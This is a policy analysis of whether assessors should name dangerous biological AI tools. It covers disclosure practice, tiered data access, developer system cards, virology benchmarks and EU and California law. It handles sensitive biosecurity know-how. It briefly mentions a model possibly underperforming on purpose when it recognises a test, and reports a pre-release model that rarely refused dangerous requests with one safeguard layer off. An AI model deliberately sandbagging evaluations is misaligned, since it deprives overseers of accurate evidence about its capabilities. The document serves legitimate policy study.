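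Under the heading "Models Tested", the Forum recommends that evaluators name models by default so that other researchers can interpret the results and try to repeat them. However, evaluators should not draw "undue attention to especially vulnerable models", such as one that is good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards. The Forum considers naming a model justified if either the results offer no insight that could significantly increase biological risk or the model is already publicly available. It concedes that naming a public model may add to the hazard, but argues that doing so gives outside security experts a chance to address the problem.

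A later passage makes no exception for public models. If the results indicate that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk, evaluators should not publish which model it is. Together, the two passages imply the following:

| | No serious weakness | A serious, exploitable weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model not publicly available | Name it | Do not name it |
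| Model publicly available | Name it | Name it, according to "Models Tested"; do not name it, according to the later passage |

The passages therefore conflict over a public model with a serious weakness, which is the case that matters most for Tool A.

Evaluators could try to satisfy both passages by listing every model they tested without revealing which one has the weakness. This would work for a study of ten models but not for a study of one. It would also defeat the Forum's reason for naming public models, because outside experts would not know which model to work on.

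If a model runs on its developer's servers, evaluators could use a better solution: tell the developer first and name the model publicly later. The Forum recommends keeping findings about an exploitable vulnerability out of public reports until the developer has fixed it. It also suggests that evaluators could share the details more widely after a set period, such as 12 months. If a model has open weights, nobody can fix the copies already in circulation, so evaluators could only wait for the set period to end. The Forum does not explain why a name would be safer to publish after a year.

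The Forum also restricts to its middle tier, for trusted networks only, any statement that some unnamed model can be exploited. Read literally, this rule is stricter than category-level reporting, although the Forum lets evaluators publish an overall risk level.

Some experts want evaluators to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. This is sensible for a single evaluation. But if evaluators routinely name the models that pass and withhold the names of those that fail, readers will start to suspect that any well-known model missing from the reports has failed.

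### Private notice with a deadline

Software security researchers have much more experience of telling developers first. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they keep a flaw secret until the developer releases a fix, however long that takes. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and developers never fixed some of the flaws.

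The team now gives makers 90 days to release a fix, and may allow up to 14 more if one is about to appear. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install it, but the wait ends no later than 120 days after the original report. If no fix arrives, the team publishes at the deadline. By July 2025, it had counted 1,927 flaws since introducing the extension in 2015. Makers had fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, and the team had published the remaining 60 without a fix. These figures suggest that private notice works much better when the recipient knows the sender will eventually publish the details, though they are the team's own and makers may have become faster for other reasons too.

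In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it names the affected product early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish who received the report, which product it concerns, the date of the report and the date of the deadline, but would still withhold the flaw itself (Willis, 2025).

Project Zero's list names products with reported flaws but does not describe the flaws. This is the reverse of category-level reporting in the Global Risk Index, which describes problems without naming the tools that have them. The list is mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their own products. A phone maker that uses another company's chip, for example, can see that a flaw has been reported and ask about the fix.

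The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed flaws within their deadlines and six past them. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team does publicly list its own employer's overdue flaws.

Willis did not think the early notices would help attackers, and called them "an alert, not a blueprint". Any moderately complex software has flaws, so people learn little from hearing that someone has found another. The security writer Bruce Schneier was less sure, and wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

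Willis's reasoning does not apply to biological tools, because a high danger rating is rare. If an assessor sent reports only about Red tools, announcing a report to Tool A's developers would reveal the tool's rating. The assessor could instead announce every tool under examination before knowing the results, but a list of tools that experts have chosen to examine is also useful to an attacker, as the index's list of finalists would be.

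### When nobody can fix the old copies

Most people have a reason to install a software update because it protects them. A dangerous biological tool mainly threatens people who have never used it, and a user who means harm has a reason to keep the old version. Tool A's developers could release a safer version and remove the old one from their website, but they could not make anyone switch.

A protein-design tool may be dangerous because it does its intended job very well, so its developers may have no flaw to fix. By contrast, a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions has usually failed to behave as its developer intended.

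A publication deadline is much less useful for dangerous biological tools than for software flaws. Project Zero can carry out its threat to publish because it believes that disclosing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. They would usually have to do a lot more work to exploit one, and a fix tends to arrive soon afterwards. An assessor who withholds Tool A's name believes that publishing it would help attackers, and no fix is coming for the copies already in circulation. The developers could therefore guess that the assessor does not want to carry out the threat.

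A deadline would be more credible if missing it led to something other than publication. For example, the assessor could give the developers 90 days to respond and, if they don't, tell their university, their funder and the sites that host the tool. Any of these could act without the public learning the name. A university could require a review before the group releases its next model, and a hosting site could take down the current one. Both steps would make it harder for new users to get a copy, though they wouldn't recover existing copies.

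Sharing the names with more people in confidence creates other problems. Project Zero normally refuses to share unpublished flaws with third parties, even affected organisations. In its experience, such sharing led to a higher risk of leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A list of thirteen dangerous tools would be even easier to leak than a technical report because it fits in a text message. Sharing the list with a government adds a legal risk. In the United States, people can request unclassified information that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Congress had to pass a law to exempt the chemical-plant scenarios from such requests.

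### The two influenza papers

In 2011 and 2012, the US government tried to give some scientists, but not the public, access to the details of two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had studied whether it could start spreading between mammals. Health officials wanted the results to help them watch for similar changes in nature, while security experts feared that someone could repeat the work.

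The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, reviewed the papers before publication. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members first received them by courier in October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The group soon grew to include all 22 voting members and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers.

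In December, the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the omitted details, according to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). CTV News reported that the journals and scientists reluctantly agreed to the cuts on condition that such a system was set up.

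When the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants together in Geneva in February 2012, nobody had a workable system for sharing the details with only some people. The participants had to consider who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and whether the details could stay confidential once laboratories around the world had them. They concluded that the practical problems could not be solved in the time available. They also noted that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing information without much difficulty, because the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, though it thought the world might need such a system in future.

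American law was another obstacle to publishing part of the research and sharing the rest selectively. CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons triggered export controls, which would have made it impossible to share the withheld data. Scientists abroad therefore could not have received it.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB (2012) recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full by unanimous vote and Fouchier's by 12 to 6. The board changed its position partly because the access plan had failed. The majority also now thought that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help countries monitor the virus, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. But one member said afterwards that the board would have preferred redaction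 and had given it up as unworkable. The board urged the government to create a system for sharing sensitive findings before the next case arose.

An assessor of biological AI tools would face some of the same difficulties. Specialists could probably guess several of the withheld names, just as influenza researchers could have filled in the missing methods. A government may also be less willing to cooperate if it learns that others know about a dangerous tool made in its own universities. The assessor's task is easier in other respects, because a few dozen hosting sites, funders and regulators could do much of what is needed, whereas the influenza findings had to reach laboratories wherever the virus was circulating. The main lesson is that assessors should set up the private channel before they promise to use it.

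### A channel built in advance

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by researchers at Microsoft and several partners on AI protein design and the screening of DNA orders. The journal had rejected an earlier version because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025). When the researchers consulted governments and biosecurity groups, some urged them to publish everything and others urged restraint. They published the paper but restricted access to some of the data and code.

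The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access to the restricted material. Beckwith (2025) describes the scheme in *Strengthening biosecurity screening for genes that encode proteins of concern*. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and a brief explanation of their intended use. An IBBIS committee checks whether the information is accurate and the proposed use is legitimate. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, with the study's code in the highest, and applicants receive only what suits their purpose.

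Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. The restrictions can end if the risks subside, and another trusted organisation can take over the scheme if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard. The editors of *Science* agreed that the scheme adequately balances security with the journal's rules on sharing data and code.

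The scheme specifies who may apply and who decides, which were two of the questions that the WHO group could not resolve. It also allows the restrictions to end. An assessor who withholds the names of AI tools could do the same by setting a date to review each name. The assessor might then release the name of a tool that newer ones had clearly surpassed, for example, or one whose rating had proved wrong.

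But this kind of access works less well for names than for data. A researcher who wants to repeat the *Science* study knows that the restricted data exist and can ask for them, but a scientist who uses Tool A has no particular reason to suspect that it is on a list of dangerous tools, so they may never apply to see the list. The assessor would have to contact users directly or ask hosting sites to warn anyone who downloads the tool.

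### Managing access to the tools themselves

If people had to pass a check before using a dangerous tool, its name would be much less useful to an attacker. NTI's managed access framework sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and sets requirements for each. The requirements are stricter for downloading a full model than for using it through an API, because a developer who hosts the model can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place.

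| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access it |

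The basic check is little more than registration. The developer automatically verifies an email address or phone number and gets evidence that the person belongs to a relevant institution or group. To confirm that someone has a reason to use the tool, the developer might hold a video call or check a passport, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would also check the plans, for instance by looking at the grant or contacting a colleague. NTI based these steps on how DNA suppliers check their customers, though it notes that suppliers often ask for more when an order resembles part of a pathogen.

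Access through an API can also help legitimate users, since many scientists lack the computers or programming skills to run a downloaded model. Some developers already offer both routes. For example, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but provides the model's weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. Commercial interests, as well as security concerns, often influence such arrangements.

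Access checks reveal the ratings that an assessor may want to keep secret. If a site follows NTI's framework and asks for a project plan before a download, anyone who visits the page can tell that the tool is at level 4. This could lead people to an older version that is still freely available elsewhere, though it matters little if every copy is behind the same check. A site could hide the levels by applying the same checks to every tool, but this would inconvenience the users of harmless ones.

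Most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share their tools openly, so a group that restricts access may find it harder to publish. Running the checks is also expensive. University groups often have no money or staff for it, and their members leave. NTI therefore wants funders to pay for shared platforms that would handle the checks for many developers. NTI's Jaime Yassif says the organisation plans to define the risk levels more clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

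### Who counts as trusted

Most of these schemes use a person's employer as evidence of good intentions. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on it more systematically by having research institutions vouch for the people who use biological models. A company hosting a model would then not have to guess a user's intentions from what they type. Institutions already vet researchers when they hire and train them, and biosafety and ethics committees review their work. Most biological designs also have no practical effect without laboratory testing, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration.

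This is probably a better test than an email address, but the result depends on the institution as much as the person. A malicious employee of a respected university would pass, while an honest scientist with a good reason to use the tool might fail because they work at a new company or a little-known college. NTI's interviewees warned that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. They suggested flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person rather than software judge the evidence.

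Some systems already screen users automatically by country. BSI Systems, which sells software for managing access to research data, advertises "automatic rejection of users from Countries of Concern". Governments may have good reasons for such a rule when the data are sensitive, but applying it to a warning about a biological tool may exclude the tool's developers and many of its users. Downloaded copies will still work in those countries, even if people there aren't told about the risk.

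Scientists may also mistrust whoever runs the platform. NTI's interviewees thought scientists abroad might find it hard to use one run by the American government. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Delays can exclude people too. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* form, for researchers who want to work with restricted terms or sequences on its biology platform, states that approval can take up to 30 days. That may be acceptable for a planned project but not for a laboratory responding to an outbreak.

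An assessor could sort the details of a finding by who may see them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains how specialists sorted 542 biology prompts for general-purpose models in a similar way. They decided that models should refuse 249 of them for everyone, however well qualified, and answer another 149 only for verified researchers. In the case of a finding about Tool A, a site hosting the tool needs to know that it is dangerous but does not need the threat model.

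### Who checks the gatekeeper

A committee that decides who gets the names can make mistakes that outsiders will struggle to detect. If it approves the wrong person, a leak may eventually reveal the mistake, but when it wrongly refuses a scientist, probably only that scientist will know. A cautious committee could therefore turn away too many people for years without anyone noticing.

The *Science* scheme has one outside check, because people can complain to the journal about access to the data. Microsoft paid for the scheme, which guards its own researchers' data, but it provided the money as an endowment. This partly protects the scheme, because Microsoft cannot threaten to withhold next year's funding. The small size of the field is a harder problem to solve. According to Longterm Wiki, IBBIS began as part of NTI, became a separate organisation in 2024 and has about ten staff. NTI wrote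 a framework for deciding who gets access to biological tools and created the organisation that makes such decisions for the *Science* data. This is not improper, but people with similar training and contacts are likely to share blind spots.

The influenza dispute shows why outsiders need to see how a gatekeeper reaches its decisions. The NSABB published its vote and the minority's reasons, but the public learned only from a leaked letter that board member Michael Osterholm, an influenza expert, thought the March meeting had been "one-sided" and designed to produce a particular outcome. Several members also told CTV News that they had not had a chance to approve the final wording of the board's report.

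A gatekeeper could publish the number of requests it receives and refuses, how long it takes to decide, and which countries the applicants come from, without revealing anything about the tools. It could also let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the committee.

Governments also need scrutiny before they receive the names, because officials could pass the names to a weapons programme instead of using them to make the tools safer. A state's own specialists could probably find the leading tools anyway, so this risk is a stronger argument against sharing detailed threat models than against sharing names.

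Countries that do not trust one another's gatekeepers could still agree on what an evaluation should report. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, have set up a working group on biological evaluations of AI systems, with technical input from SecureBio. Experts from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States will develop shared terms and a minimum standard for reporting results. The organisers point out that a result depends on how evaluators set up and test a model, so readers may mistake a difference in method for a difference between models. The group will have to decide whether the minimum includes the model's name, and whether evaluators must publish it or share it only with one another. The decision will also affect scientists in most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, although the organisers have not announced any members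 from those regions apart from China.

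## Where systems are already named: developers' reports, government tests and law

Developers of general-purpose models routinely name the systems they assess. With most major releases, the leading companies publish a model report, also called a system card, that describes how they tested the model, how dangerous they consider it and what safeguards they have added. Some of these reports conclude that a named product could help someone make a biological weapon. The Global Risk Index withholds this kind of statement about its thirteen Red tools.

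### How developers announce a danger rating

OpenAI rates a model High in biology under its Preparedness Framework if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025 a company official said that some successors of its o3 model would probably reach that level, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025). The next month OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, but would treat it as High as a precaution.

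Anthropic made a similar choice that year. It applied stricter protections, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*.

OpenAI's wording has since become firmer. In its *GPT-5.6* card, OpenAI was still "treating" all three models in that family as High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 statement that both new models "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers tests for Critical, the next level up. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, doubts that the models reach Critical but is not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

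Anthropic uses two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

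The card includes evidence that readers can use to dispute that judgement. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. They also found that it made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. In a defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease specialists from those of the other biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That result is somewhat at odds with the CB-2 verdict, although Anthropic says the specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed.

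The card's summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the section on test results concludes only that it "may cross" the threshold. Because the model is named, outsiders have been able to review such questions, which nobody could do for an unnamed Red tool. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

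### What the reports leave out

Developers name the model but withhold much of the evidence. Anthropic publishes experts' scores for attack scenarios without describing the scenarios. OpenAI also has to keep some test material private for the test to work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers.

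Unreleased models are a partial exception to the practice of naming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and refers to one system only as "Model 2". Such a label is harder for outsiders to match to a system than a label in a survey of biological tools would be, because there is no public catalogue of a company's unreleased models.

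### Why naming one's own model is different

When Anthropic calls Claude dangerous, it can decide at the same time who may use the dangerous capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic released an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Someone who reads the danger rating and opens Fable therefore can't use the abilities behind the rating unless they find a way around the safeguards.

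Naming Claude or GPT in a system card also saves an attacker very little searching, because both are so well known that a person who wants help from a general-purpose model will think of them anyway. By contrast, few people outside protein design could name any of the 57 tools that the index rated.

The developer also chooses when to disclose, and can announce the danger and the remedy together, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That statement linked a named model to actual misuse, but the company could report that it had already acted.

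Fairness matters less when companies name themselves, because a developer that rates its own model too harshly harms only itself. The greater worry is a rating that is too low. The gentic.news article argues that when the evidence is unclear, a company will tend to conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels to counter this.

None of this requires a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) covers biological tests, safeguards and a system of trust-based access for a life sciences model. The developer of a specialised biological tool could do the same if it hosted the tool itself.

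A developer that releases open weights gives up this control, so its reasons for naming must be different. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared Code World Model, which writes and reasons about computer code, with three open models, one each from Meta, OpenAI and the Qwen team. It found that Code World Model performed no better than the others on chemical and biological tests and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk.

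That reasoning works only for a model that is no more dangerous than what people can already download. It also depends on a complete comparison, and Meta did not test what the model could do after a malicious user had retrained it, though it acknowledged that such tests would be valuable. If each developer compares its release with the most capable current open models, the accepted level of danger can rise over time without any single release appearing to raise it.

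### How fully developers describe their tests

Readers can make only limited use of a named result if they cannot tell how the developer obtained it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still score highly if the developer described it honestly.

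The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover, for example, what threat a test is relevant to, how many questions it contains, how human experts did on it and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. One criterion requires the exact version of the model to be stated. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a single test normally has to meet at most 23.

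McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details could help an attacker. They recommend that the developer leave these details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is more specific than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, because the public report gives some evidence that an outsider has seen the missing material. An assessor of biological tools could likewise ask an outsider to confirm the ratings of tools that the public report does not name.

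They also think that detailed reporting matters most for open-weight models, because developers often cannot reverse a release. The argument for withholding names rests on the same fact. The two positions are compatible if the assessment happens before release, when a bad result can still stop it, but assessors usually evaluate biological tools after release.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose these three for being among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts independently judged most of the tests, the three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams then had a chance to object.

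Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, but only eight were met in full. The counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

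The three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not violating a standard they had agreed to. The companies have published many reports since. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for instance, includes the scoring guide its experts used.

### Named models and private questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) separates a model's name from the sensitive content of an assessment. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Models taking the test must troubleshoot problems in virology experiments, and many questions include images. In the recommended format, a model must pick out every correct statement from a list. Human experts average about 22%.

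SecureBio keeps its test questions private but publishes the scores of named models, which reveal neither the questions nor the answers. Published questions could end up in a model's training data, which would make later scores meaningless, and the answers might help someone fix a failed experiment.

Keeping the questions private makes it harder for readers to notice when two scores are not comparable. The table shows the same models' results on two versions of the test.

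| Model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 59% (choose one answer) | 35% (choose all correct answers) |
| OpenAI o3 | 59% (choose one answer) | 44% (choose all correct answers) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% (older implementation) | 55% (updated implementation) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% (older implementation) | 59% (updated implementation) |

OpenAI used the easier format in its o3 report and found no improvement over o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder format, and o3 scored nine points higher. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may no longer distinguish between strong models. The update reversed the order of the two Claude models. Anthropic does not regard those differences as meaningful, but a reader who saw only one column might conclude that one model was more dangerous. Because the testers had named the models, others could retest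 them and compare the results.

SecureBio also tests models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an early version of the model a score of about 61% on the VCT. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects what the model knows more than what an ordinary user can get from it.

The same report shows private notification working well. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. One finding was that, with one layer of safeguards switched off, the model rarely refused a class of dangerous requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every such request with that layer still off. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published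 its account on 2 December.

By then SecureBio could name the model and describe the weakness without giving anyone a way to exploit it, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and hosts it on its own servers.

Nevertheless, a public chart ranking models by virology skill is close to what assessors of biological tools refuse to publish. Safeguards on hosted models partly explain this difference in disclosure, but Meta also used the VCT to compare named open-weight models. Other explanations are that those models are already well known, and that knowing a model answers virology questions well helps an attacker less than knowing which specialised tool is rated Red.

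### What government testers name

Government testers have used both approaches. In May 2024 the British institute now called the AI Security Institute published results for five leading models, including tests of their knowledge of chemistry and biology, and identified the models only by colour. Few leading models were available at the time, so readers could narrow down the possibilities much further than they could among 57 biological tools.

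But the institute has no general rule against naming models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the tests of both models covered biology. More recently, its findings on named models have appeared in developers' reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend (its alignment) and how easily people can monitor it.

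The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), named three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in an evaluation published in September 2025. It compared them with American models on subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity, general science and political censorship. The evaluation had no section on biological weapons, so it is not a precedent for publicly naming a foreign model as a biological danger.

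The difference probably has more to do with access than with views about information hazards. A tester who needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model has a reason to let the company decide how the results appear. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without the company's cooperation, and it had less reason to protect a foreign competitor's reputation. Most biological tools are also open, so anyone can test them without asking, and their developers have little influence over what the tester publishes.

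Governments can also learn about a named model before the public does. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of trusted partners whose identities the government knew.

### Legal duties that attach to a name

Some laws apply to particular models, so someone has to identify those models before the law can have an effect. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", including assessing and reducing the risk that a model makes biological weapons easier to develop. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model meets the conditions, and the Commission must publish a list of such models and keep it up to date. The provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information but does not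 mention information hazards.

An entry on the list would normally reveal little about a model's biological abilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that define this class if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, so a chatbot could qualify on training compute alone. But if the Commission added a specialised protein model trained with well below that amount, readers would infer that officials were worried about its biological abilities, even if the published decision gave no details.

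California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release such a model. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with biological weapons. Anthropic lists the law among those its compliance framework covers.

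SB 53 allows a developer to make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer can therefore redact the details of a biological test, but redacting the name of a product it is launching would make little sense. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

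The requirement to explain redactions would suit assessors of biological tools. Manlangit and colleagues had to guess why the Global Risk Index left out the names of its finalists. The index could have given the reason in one sentence without revealing anything about the tools.

### Showing that a law misses a model

Neither law seems to cover most biological tools, and it is hard to show this without discussing a real one. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the AI Act does not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3, the protein model that produced a new fluorescent protein, though they think it should.

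Their argument depends on how the Act defines a general-purpose model. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not specify whether many tasks within one field are enough. One of its explanatory recitals suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data in a certain way, should count, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Another recital gives examples involving text, audio, images and video, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of something broader than proteins.

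Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, ESM3 would not count as a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what the definition excludes.

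The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the 10^25 threshold, and the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But it can do so only if the model is general-purpose in the first place. Qureshi and colleagues therefore propose several remedies:

- The Commission could read the definition more broadly and designate ESM3, in which case it would have to publish the decision.
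- It could revise the guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

Because the paper names its example, readers can check the numbers, and one of them looks wrong. Qureshi and colleagues state that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, about ten times the level in the guidelines. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of training data). For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21, roughly a fifteenth of the level. For the largest version, with 98 billion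 parameters, it gives about 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer to 1.07 × 10^24. The published figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version.

If so, dropping the language requirement from the guidelines would bring the largest version under them but not the smallest, which people can download and which Qureshi and colleagues focus on. To cover the smallest, the Commission would also have to change the computing criterion. The error doesn't undermine their main conclusion and, if anything, widens the gap in the law. But a policymaker relying on the paper would need to know about it, and nobody could have found it if the paper had described the model only as "a leading protein model".

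An invented model was enough for RAND's scoring method, and one could also show that a definition has a gap. It could not show that the definition misses a real system, and the Commission cannot designate an invented model. Manlangit and colleagues did not need a particular tool because their claim was about a whole class of designs, whereas Qureshi and colleagues had to apply numerical thresholds to a particular system.

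Even so, the legal argument depends only on a model's size, training and types of input, which determine whether the Act covers it. Its developers have published all of these. Arguing that a protein model ought to be regulated does require describing the danger, but an author could describe it for protein-design models in general. The paper would then still name ESM3 but would not add a detailed link between that model and a hazard.

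### Regulating data by category

A law can avoid naming models if it regulates their training data instead. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that developers might use to train AI. Its co-authors include Toby Webster, a lead author on the Global Risk Index.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
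|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Certain hazardous properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Certain hazardous properties of viruses likely to infect people |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known forms |

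Anyone could use level 0 data without restriction, and each higher level would have stricter controls. For especially sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure computing system instead of downloading the data, and the system could stop them from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous material. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

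There is some evidence that this would work. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models that did worse on tasks involving certain viruses after their developers left out data on those viruses. An official could apply the levels without deciding which existing tools are dangerous, so there would be no list of tools that could leak, and no developer would be accused by mistake. Controls on data could also make open release safer, because people who downloaded a model would find it harder to get the data needed to make it more dangerous.

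The proposal still reveals which kinds of data matter most, and publishing a particular dataset's level would publicly rate the danger of that dataset by name. That is less of a problem than naming an open tool, because the level would come with restrictions on access. Similarly, Anthropic can call its own model dangerous because it restricts access to it.

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. They acknowledge that some models can already use genetic sequences to predict how well a virus will spread or survive, without the experimental measurements that the higher levels would protect. If models become good at generalising in this way, the levels will need revising. The restrictions would also apply only to newly created data, so they would not affect tools that people have already downloaded.

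## Weighing the two arguments for particular kinds of system

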